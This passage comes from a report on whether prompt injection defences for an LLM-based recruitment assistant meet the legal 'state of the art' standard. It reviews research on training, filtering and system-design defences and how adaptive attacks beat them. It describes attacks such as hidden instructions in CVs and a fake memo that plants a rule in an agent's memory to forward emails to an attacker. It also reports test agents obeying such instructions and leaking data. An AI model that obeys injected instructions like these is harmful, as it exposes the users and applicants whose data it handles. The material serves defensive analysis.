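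Another of their criteria is that the manufacturer should control all its security functions and not rely on other suppliers for them. This is difficult for companies that build on someone else's model. The recruitment assistant's provider, for example, relies on a supplier if its main protection is the way the model's developer trained the model. Bartels and colleagues accept less reliable third-party components only if the rest of the security architecture makes up for them.

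The 2023 edition includes 30 groups of technical measures, none specific to language models. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists safeguards against prompt injection and model poisoning among the 2025 edition's new topics, but does not report a rating for any of them. These safeguards may not have been rated. UNINET's slides from before publication list the effect of AI on information security as an extra topic, separate from the regular measures, and the equivalent extra topic in the 2023 edition, ransomware, was in an appendix outside the chapter of rated measures. CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, an industry newsletter that reviewed the 2025 edition, confirms that the edition still classifies measures by recognition and proof in practice, but mentions no rating for a language model defence either.

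The guideline is not binding, but Clyde & Co expect authorities and courts to rely on it when they assess security under the GDPR. A court that consulted it about the doctored CV would learn that experts in 2025 regarded prompt injection as a threat that companies should address, so a provider could hardly claim that the attack was obscure. Without a rating, however, the court would not learn which defence was good enough.

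Industry bodies' judgments about the state of the art also call for some caution. Many members of TeleTrusT's task force work for companies that sell security products. Schmitz observes that industry associations have an interest in gaining approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. CyberCompare, however, found that some recommendations in TeleTrusT's 2025 edition go far beyond what insurers and common standards require.

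### Where other definitions put the line

EU environmental law defines a similar idea more fully. Operators of large industrial plants must use the "best available techniques", and Article 3(10) of Directive 2010/75/EU defines each word of that phrase, as Schmitz sets out. "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" techniques are those developed on a scale that allows the industry to use them under economically and technically viable conditions, as long as the operator has reasonable access to them. "Techniques" include both a plant's technology and the way the plant is designed, built, maintained and operated. German lawyers broadly agree that the state of the art in this field is at least as demanding as the best available techniques.

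The environmental version also has a practical advantage. Its techniques are the basis for emission limits, so an inspector can check what comes out of a chimney against a limit. No comparable limit exists for how often a language model may follow instructions in a stranger's CV.

Machinery law resembles the AI Act more closely, because both regulate products through general safety requirements and harmonised standards. According to KAN, the official guide to the Machinery Directive says that a technical solution counts as state of the art only if it uses the most effective technical means, is generally available on the market, and has a reasonable cost given the total cost of that category of machine and the seriousness of the possible harm. Manufacturers do not have to adopt solutions that are still in development.

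The guide includes cost in the definition of state of the art, whereas Schmitz treats it separately. The two approaches will often give the same result, but they might not under the AI Act. Article 8(1) does not mention cost, so a provider could use the guide's definition to argue that an extremely expensive defence is not state of the art. This argument would not help a company that is merely poor, because the guide's test is based on the cost of the category of machine, not the manufacturer's finances.

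Article 8(1) of the AI Act also adds "generally acknowledged" to "state of the art", which in the German version reads like a mix of the lowest and middle *Kalkar* levels. The expression has a history in product law. In its general guide to EU product rules, which KAN cites, the European Commission assumes that harmonised standards reflect a "generally acknowledgeable" state of the art. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, equates the generally acknowledged state of the art with accepted good practice and adds that this need not be the most advanced solution. If courts read Article 8(1) the same way, a promising defence that only a few specialists recognise would not yet be required for the recruitment assistant.

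By contrast, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines the state of the art, in the glossary of its safety and security chapter, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Because it includes research, this definition is closer to the top *Kalkar* level than to the middle one. It suits the code, which deals with systemic risk and whose signatories include companies that do much of the research themselves. It would be a mistake to apply the definition to Article 15, because the code covers different duties and "generally acknowledged" is hard to reconcile with a forefront that most of the field has not reached.

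### "Reasonable security" in the United States

The nearest American counterpart is "reasonable security". California's Civil Code, for example, requires businesses that hold certain personal information to maintain reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information. As in Europe, the provision does not list the required measures.

In American law, following an industry's custom is not always enough to be reasonable. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which arose after a gale sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and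 "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he expressed the underlying comparison as an inequality. A precaution is due if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss.

The result in *The T.J. Hooper* resembles the middle *Kalkar* level, since a company cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. A provider that lets its assistant email anyone without approval would gain little from showing that rival products do the same. But the tug owners had neglected a device that worked, so the case is less helpful where nobody sells a reliable safeguard.

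### When the best available measure is known to fail

If the assistant's provider has installed the most effective prompt injection filter on the market, but researchers have already published a way to bypass it, it is unclear whether the provider has met the state-of-the-art standard.

Bartels and colleagues summarise the state of the art as the best performance available on the market for achieving the legal security objective. If "best" only means best compared with the alternatives, a provider using the best available filter has done enough on this point, however weak that filter is. The machinery guide supports that reading, because it says manufacturers are not expected to use solutions that do not exist yet. But the official German definition requires a measure's practical suitability to appear assured. If even the best filter has a published bypass, it may fail that test, and then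 no filter would be state of the art.

The rule that companies should drop compromised measures works well for a broken encryption algorithm, because there is normally a sound replacement. But a filter that misses some attacks still stops others and has no sound replacement, so removing it would leave the applicants worse off. It makes more sense to keep the filter and give it less weight in the security assessment.

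The comparison should also cover more than filters. The German definition includes "modes of operation", and the environmental one includes how a plant is designed and run. By analogy, the comparison would include limits on what the assistant can open or send. A provider with the best filter could therefore still fall short if a better overall system design was available.

Some risk will always remain, and the Court in *Kalkar* refused to require absolute certainty because that would rule out almost any official approval of technology. It held that citizens must accept uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason. This reasoning helps providers only to a limited extent. The Court had in mind reactor accidents so unlikely that they were practically excluded, whereas a prompt injection that works in one attempt out of fifty will often succeed for an attacker who can try fifty times.

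The most workable reading is therefore that the state of the art determines which measures a provider must consider, and a separate judgement determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the AI Act, that judgement falls under Article 9(5). A provider might use the best measures available and still have to remove a function, or keep the product off the market, because too much risk remains.

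None of these definitions indicates how much is too much, and neither does official guidance on language models. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the BSI published countermeasures against inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards. According to a notice reposted by Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention organisation, the list is not exhaustive and its practical value depends strongly on the individual case. The notice advises those responsible to keep up with the state of the art through their own research and to base their risk assessment on what they find.

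## How well do model training and filters stop prompt injection?

The better model-level defences stop nearly all the injections on a fixed list, but most fail once an attacker adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences that got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Language models released in 2026 resist injection much better than earlier ones, according to their developers' published figures, but none of those figures is a guarantee.

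### Training the model

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. The model first learns to continue text, then learns from examples to carry out requests, which is called *instruction tuning*. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) regard the second stage as a core cause of prompt injection. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear, including in the middle of a CV.

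The StruQ defence combines ordinary software with a different kind of instruction tuning. The software puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate sections, marked with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, so an applicant cannot fake the start of a new section. Half of the tuning examples are normal. In most of the others, the data section contains a stray instruction, and the correct answer ignores it. The model learns from these examples to act only on the prompt section.

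Only the software half of StruQ resembles a parameterised query. The software can guarantee that an applicant's text stays in the data section, but not that the model will ignore an instruction there, because that depends on what the model learned from its training examples.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 tasks and an injection that tried to make the model print a set phrase. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time without StruQ and at most 2% of the time with it. Automated attacks tailored to each task succeeded more often against StruQ. The success rate of one fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest, which requires access to the model's inner workings, still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. StruQ hardly changed the quality of the models' normal answers.

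SecAlign, StruQ's successor, trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the developer's task over the one that follows the injected instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks by Jia and colleagues succeeded against StruQ in 80% to 100% of cases. They succeeded against SecAlign in 46% of cases on one benchmark and 88% on another.

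OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks the developer's system message highest, then the user's message, then tool outputs. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking source when two conflict. In the recruitment assistant, the provider's rules would outrank the recruiter's requests, and both would outrank the CV. Unlike a simple split between prompt and data, the hierarchy therefore also addresses direct injection, such as a recruiter's attempt to waive a qualification. OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. According to Narisetty and colleagues, existing attacks still succeeded against that model in 68% of cases on one benchmark and 75% on another.

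A provider whose product does one narrow job can also train a model for that job alone. Chen and colleagues describe one such defence, Jatmo, which brought attack success below 1%. However, it needs a newly trained model for every task, and Nasr and colleagues list it among the defences whose developers tested them only on a fixed set of attacks.

### Marking and scanning the text

Some defences change the text around the CV rather than the model. *Spotlighting* uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. A provider can add both to any model in an afternoon.

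Other defences scan text before the main model acts on it, usually with a *classifier*, a small model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. The classifier scores each piece of text, and the software blocks or flags anything above a threshold. These classifiers typically process only about 512 tokens at a time, so the software has to split a longer document into pieces and flag the whole document if any piece exceeds the threshold.

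A provider can also ask a second, general-purpose language model whether a document contains text planted to manipulate an automated reader. This guard costs more to run than a classifier but can better judge an instruction's purpose. However, it is also a language model reading untrusted text, and Narisetty and colleagues cite a warning from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that attackers can use prompt injection against the guard too.

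Two research defences use a hidden test instead of asking a model to judge the text. Data Sentinel tells a guard model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the document has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the recruitment assistant tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the CV rather than the recruiter.

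### What happens when the attacker adapts

Many of the good results for these defences come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary office tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel accounts, and plants an attacker's instructions in the material the agent's tools return, for a total of 629 test cases. It records both whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task, so a defence cannot score well just by making the agent useless. Researchers can run new attacks in AgentDojo, but most have used the standard set, which anyone designing a defence can study in advance.

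Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took the opposite approach with twelve defences, ten of which target prompt injection. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it and refined it using feedback. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
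|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking the text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

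The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases.

The original papers on most of the twelve defenses reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, let through 2%. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, even when attackers made some attempt to adapt. StruQ is a partial exception, since Chen and colleagues had themselves published the 58% result and written that their system was not yet fully secure.

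Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and repeated attempts, and the automated attacks on classifiers could use the classifier's score after each attempt. The high rates therefore do not mean that nine out of ten doctored CVs would get through. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they warn against using the numbers to rank the defences. The results on fixed attacks are probably a better guide to the risk from an ordinary applicant, while the adaptive results are a better guide to the risk from a data thief who can practise.

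People were still better attackers than software. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A provider that tests its product only with automated tools could therefore miss weaknesses that a patient person would find.

The legal puzzle, in which the best available filter has a published bypass, is close to the real situation. Model Armor is a commercial Google service, and attackers beat it more than 90% of the time in published research. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most injections found in real CVs are unsophisticated.

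### False alarms

A filter can stop every attack by blocking everything, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured both rates for eleven freely downloadable classifiers on legal contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, which reviews contracts with language models. Contracts are a hard test because they are full of legitimate commands ("the supplier shall...") and the other party, which wrote the document, may want to mislead the reader. People who write CVs may also want to mislead the reader, but CVs contain fewer commands.

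The eleven classifiers did badly on 683 commercial contracts and a public collection of 510 more. Two of them flagged over 90% of the clean commercial contracts and all of the public ones. Another raised no false alarms but detected almost nothing. When Heimann and colleagues set the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms, no classifier detected more than 38% of the injected instructions. A simple search for five kinds of suspicious wording detected 22% with almost no false alarms, and no classifier beat it on both detection and false alarms.

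Most of the classifiers seemed to react to familiar attack vocabulary rather than to an instruction's purpose. Seven of them gave an instruction a lower score when it was explicitly addressed to an AI system, although a normal contract has little reason to address one. Newer versions were not always better. The second version of Protect AI's classifier flagged 61% of the clean commercial contracts, against 0.6% for the first, so installing the update would have made a company's filter almost unusable for checking such contracts.

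General-purpose language models did far better as guards. Claude Opus 4.8, with a prompt that explained what to look for, raised no false alarms on either collection. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged between 2% and 5% of clean contracts and tended to misclassify harmless instructions to AI systems, such as a request to include the contract's date in every summary. Heimann and colleagues then had Haiku screen every contract and Opus check only the ones Haiku flagged. This caught 90% of the injections with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every contract.

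The 90% figure should be read with the same caution as the early results for StruQ or spotlighting, because nobody revised the attacks after seeing what the guard caught. The sample was also small, with 60 contracts for each type of attack. The comparison between the classifiers and the language models is more reliable than the 90% figure, since both were tested on the same texts.

Heimann and colleagues also tested statements that contain no instruction and only claim that lawyers have already settled the point. The classifiers missed nearly all of these, but the language models caught a meaningful share. Such statements are not prompt injection under the draft European definition. A provider that cares about correct scores still has reason to look for them, because they closely resemble claims that Roy and colleagues found effective when planted in CVs. Those claims said that someone in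 authority had waived a missing qualification.

Real attacks in CVs are so rare that even a filter with a low false-alarm rate would flag mostly honest applicants. If about seven CVs in ten thousand contain a hidden instruction, as Zhang and colleagues' figures imply, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 honest applicants for every seven attackers, even if it caught every attack. Automatically rejecting flagged applications would therefore mostly punish honest applicants. Sending them to a recruiter is fairer, but Heimann and colleagues point out that people who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to alarms.

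Longer documents also raise more false alarms. The classifiers read a document in pieces, and a typical contract in the study filled 13. If each piece independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 12% of clean contracts would trigger one. A two-page CV fills only two or three pieces, so the classifiers might do better in recruitment than on contracts. A provider would have to measure this on real CVs, because the results transfer poorly even from one contract question to another.

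### The newest models

Some developers now publish how often attacks on their models succeed. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only one publishing detailed figures, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The table combines figures for Claude Opus 4.5 quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

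| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
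| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment but failed against most attackers in another environment, so a provider that quoted only the coding result would give a very misleading picture. The number of attempts matters nearly as much, since Opus 4.5 looks fairly safe after one attempt but unsafe after a hundred.

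The clearest evidence of progress comes from the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Later models seem to have kept or extended this gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, described the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covered, but also noted that the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

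Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. This matters for recruitment because a product that reads thousands of CVs may not use the most expensive model for each one. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for quick and repetitive work.

Resistance to prompt injection varies widely between developers' models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results from April 2026, compares 14 models on a benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. After 100 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 4.8% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and in up to 75.6% against Google's Gemini models. This gap shows that the choice of model can change the risk more than any of the added filters that Nasr and colleagues tested,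 although Google has since released newer models and the two companies may compare differently now. A provider that has to compare its protection with what the market offers should therefore compare language models as well as security products.

No prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. According to The Decoder, this result depends on Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's own products that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Blocking actions is a system-level defence, so the result does not measure the model alone. Without these layers, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of cases. The rate for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, was only 0.93% without them, which suggests that the most capable model is not always the most resistant.

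A company that builds a recruitment assistant on Opus 5 cannot assume that the zero result applies to its product, which would need an equivalent of Auto Mode. The figures for Fable 5.1 may not apply to another company's product either, because that product may be set up differently. Anthropic tested the model in the setup its users get, where some requests go to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier is triggered.

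Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can push an agent into a harmful action, so they are better evidence about the theft of interview notes than about inflated scores. A model that refuses an instruction to email confidential files can still give an applicant a higher score because of a sentence that makes them sound more qualified.

### Can anyone fully solve the problem?

Several of the organisations that know most about prompt injection doubt that it will ever be completely solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). David C expressed similar doubts in a piece the NCSC published the same month. OpenAI has a commercial reason to lower expectations of its agents, but the NCSC does not, and its advice is inconvenient for companies that want to sell agents.

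Narisetty and colleagues give the most developed argument that security has to come from outside the model. They point out that natural language, unlike SQL, has no formal grammar that separates commands from values, and that developers train models to follow instructions written in it. They also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, in which current models did not reliably keep instructions and data apart, and neither better prompts nor further training fixed this. They conclude that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model.

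The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that known ways of training a dependable boundary into today's models fall short. Like David C's view, this is not a proof about future models. Narisetty and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They claim only that model-level defences give "no guarantee", and explicitly do not claim that such defences always fail. Chen and colleagues start from the same comparison with SQL but are more hopeful. They see separating prompts from data as the right design, and their own system as a first, imperfect version of it.

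Experience with a related problem gives reason to doubt that training and filters will reliably stop prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues recall that image-recognition researchers spent a decade working on defences against pictures altered to fool classifiers, and that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Training helped substantially only when it included attacks optimised against the model as it learned, and even then only against attacks of that kind.

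Testing alone could not prove that a model resists every prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. Even zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 2%. If a developer did build a model that resisted every injection, proving it would take an argument about how the model works, not just a long run of failed attacks.

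The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers. The 2026 results make "unsolved" a poor description of the practical risk in some settings, since an attacker who once needed a handful of attempts may now need hundreds. But attackers can spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which reaches every agent that summarises them. At a success rate of 2%, about twenty agents would obey it.

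The speed of improvement affects a provider selling a product more immediately than whether prompt injection can ever be solved permanently. The protection available on the market now changes within months. A company that chose its language model carefully in early 2026 could by autumn be using one that attackers defeat several times as often as the models its competitors use.

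## How far can system design limit the harm of an injection?

System design can prevent most of the worst things a doctored CV could make the recruitment assistant do, such as emailing other candidates' interview notes to a stranger. In one set of independent tests, the strictest design kept adaptive attackers' success rate below 2%, but agents using it failed at many ordinary tasks. Restrictions on actions or data flows don't stop a doctored CV from getting a higher score.

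### Assume the model will obey

System-level defences are designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow an injected instruction, and they restrict what can happen next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less.

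The simplest restriction is *least privilege*, a computer security principle dating from the 1970s that gives a program only the access its task requires. Under this principle, the recruitment assistant could not search for other applicants' interview notes while scoring a CV.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns this idea into a quick check. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The recruitment assistant has all three, so its provider might split it into one component that reads CVs and returns scores, and another that looks up records and sends email but never sees an applicant's text.

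The rule is easy to apply but coarse. A component that reads CVs and sends email passes if it has no access to private records, but a doctored CV could make it email someone a fraudulent link.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe more precise designs. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An instruction hidden in a CV then cannot add a tool call, but it can still change what a planned call passes on, such as the text of an email.

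In the *dual-model pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing their contents. Ordinary software fills in the actual values when it carries out a tool call.

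The attacker still controls those values. If the privileged model has the applicant's email address extracted from a CV, an attacker who doctored the CV can supply someone else's address, and the assistant will write to it.

### CaMeL step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which addresses this weakness by labelling data. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to score application 4127 and email the result to the hiring manager.

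The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
cv = read_cv(4127)
score = ask_quarantined_model("Score this CV from 0 to 100", cv)
send_email(hiring_manager, score)
```

The program is complete before any model reads the CV, so a hidden line cannot add a database search to it.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. On the second line it passes the CV to the quarantined model, which returns its answer in a fixed format, here a number. If the CV contains an instruction to email the interview notes, the quarantined model can't carry it out because it has no tool for sending email.

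The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so the score is labeled as coming from the CV.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The employer's policy might allow an email only if the address comes from the recruiter or the staff directory and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message. The email to the hiring manager passes. An email that sent interview notes to an address found in a CV would meet neither condition, so the system would block it or ask the recruiter to approve it.

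Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see CaMeL as an extreme form of the dual-model pattern, in which a formal program replaces a looser plan. However, Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two working *side channels*, indirect routes by which information escapes. One arises when a secret influences a later step without appearing in the data that step sends. The other lets an attacker learn information by causing an error.

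### Security and completed tasks

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL's protection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. None of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. The models processed nearly three times as much text, which increases running costs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest.

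*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss. It tested CaMeL and three other system-level defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. The attacker was a language model that revised each injection over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. The table shows results for two of the five models tested, with PIGuard, a filter, for comparison. The completion figures come from runs without an attack.

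| Defence | How it works | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injection | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | Limits the tools and arguments allowed for each task | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
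| DRIFT | Checks each action against a plan made in advance | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments taken from untrusted text | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes a program in advance and checks data labels | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Progent let some attacks through but reduced task completion far less. GPT-5.4-mini resisted most attacks even without a defence, so adding one improved security less. With CaMeL, the agent still completed almost a third fewer tasks than without it.

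Differences between models may explain part of the gap between these results and those of CaMeL's developers, who used a more capable model and a wider set of tasks. But a model that does ordinary agent work well can still do badly with CaMeL. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of tasks without a defence and 38.6% with CaMeL.

Ma and colleagues give no margins of error and warn against reading much into small differences. Several of them also helped develop ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

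Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to outside text. Without a defence, they succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 32% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 79% when it left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A recruiter who writes "deal with today's applications" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who writes "score these twelve CVs". Progent and DRIFT often avoided the extra risk of such open-ended tasks by limiting the agent to reading, but this may leave the recruiter's work undone.

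The defenses reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate there from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each setting. They cite results from AgentDyn's developers in which no attacks succeeded against agents using CaMeL, but the agents completed no tasks.

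Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test of Progent in June 2026, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Task completion under attack fell from 45% without Progent to about 26% in the adaptive test, and the agent needed roughly fifteen times as many model calls.

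This evidence is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack by hand, and suspect that disguising the instruction as a harmless step made the agent less likely to follow it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this approach, though they acknowledge that a better attack might succeed.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, has less favourable results. Neither Progent nor a simplified check modelled on CaMeL reduced attacks by more than chance could explain, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with completion figures. The benchmark tested versions adapted for agents that use a computer's command line, so its results may not apply to the original systems. But they show that a provider cannot rely on a defence's published results after adapting it to a different product.

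### Instructions that survive in memory

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. If the recruitment assistant did this, a CV it read on Monday could add a false rule to its notes, and the assistant could then apply that rule to another applicant's documents on Tuesday.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) simulated such an attack. An agent searched a small document collection and found a fake compliance memo with an instruction to forward all outgoing emails to an "audit" address. The agent saved this rule in its memory. After two unrelated sessions, a user asked it to review its stored policies and draft a project update. When the attack succeeded, the agent sent the email to the attacker's address.

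Leong tested six defences on nine open models, with 40 runs for each combination. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs. Four filters left the rate almost unchanged at 88.9%, and adding security rules to the prompt reduced it only to 77.8%. The sixth defence removed the tool that lets the agent read its stored notes, and every attack on eight of the nine models then failed. The ninth model behaved inconsistently when Leong repeated the test.

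However, the filters were weak. Two checked only the user's request, not the memo. Another used a classifier built from just 60 examples. The last used a very small language model to judge each document, and let the document through if the model timed out or gave an unreadable answer. When Leong asked three leading commercial models to judge the same memo, they flagged it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against small or badly placed filters, but not against filters in general.

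The setup also favoured the attacker in other ways. Leong chose the nine models because they had been vulnerable in an earlier screening, and the drafting tool prompted the agent to send its draft. However, in October 2026, seven of 29 commercial model versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs.

Three others never did so in 40 runs each, but they sent hardly any email. When Leong supplied the content and explicitly asked them to send the email, all three sent it to the attacker in at least some runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in all 20. An agent can look safe in a test because it never reaches the step where the harm would occur.

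Blocking the stored notes did not always stop the attack either. Three models that Leong ran through Amazon's cloud service searched the document collection again, found the original memo and followed it, with attack success rates from 32.5% to 97.5%. In a separate experiment on two OpenAI models, no attacks succeeded in 905 runs when document search was removed as well. Clearing the recruitment assistant's memory after each applicant would therefore help only if the assistant could not find the doctored CV again. It may well find it, because employers normally keep applications in a searchable database.

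Leong did not measure how well agents performed tasks that require memory once they could no longer read their notes. When under attack, one model stopped attempting to send even the legitimate email.

### What a proof of security covers

Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has thought to test. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves several results about agents that set their plan before they read untrusted text. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified all of them.

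Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys an injected instruction. The agent is *relatively secure* if an injection reveals only those differences between secrets that the twin could also reveal through its normal work. Suppose the recruitment assistant tells anyone who asks whether a vacancy is still open. An injection that extracts this fact adds no leak, because the twin would disclose it too, but one that extracts interview notes does, because the twin never sends them to applicants.

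Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence must permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call. Any plan is then relatively secure, however easily the model is fooled, provided that each injection triggers only one tool call and that secrets do not influence when the model obeys an injection.

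If the assistant reads a CV and then opens confidential notes before it loses access to email, instructions hidden in the CV can make it email the notes to an attacker. If the assistant processes a queue of applications, it can safely regain its tools only in a new session that retains nothing from the previous CV. Dongol shows that returning the tools while the old text is still in the model's input can make the leak possible again.

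"Secure" here refers only to leaks, so the theory doesn't cover an injection that makes the assistant reject the strongest applicants or inflate a score. The definition also doesn't require the system to be useful, since a system that refuses every tool call is relatively secure.
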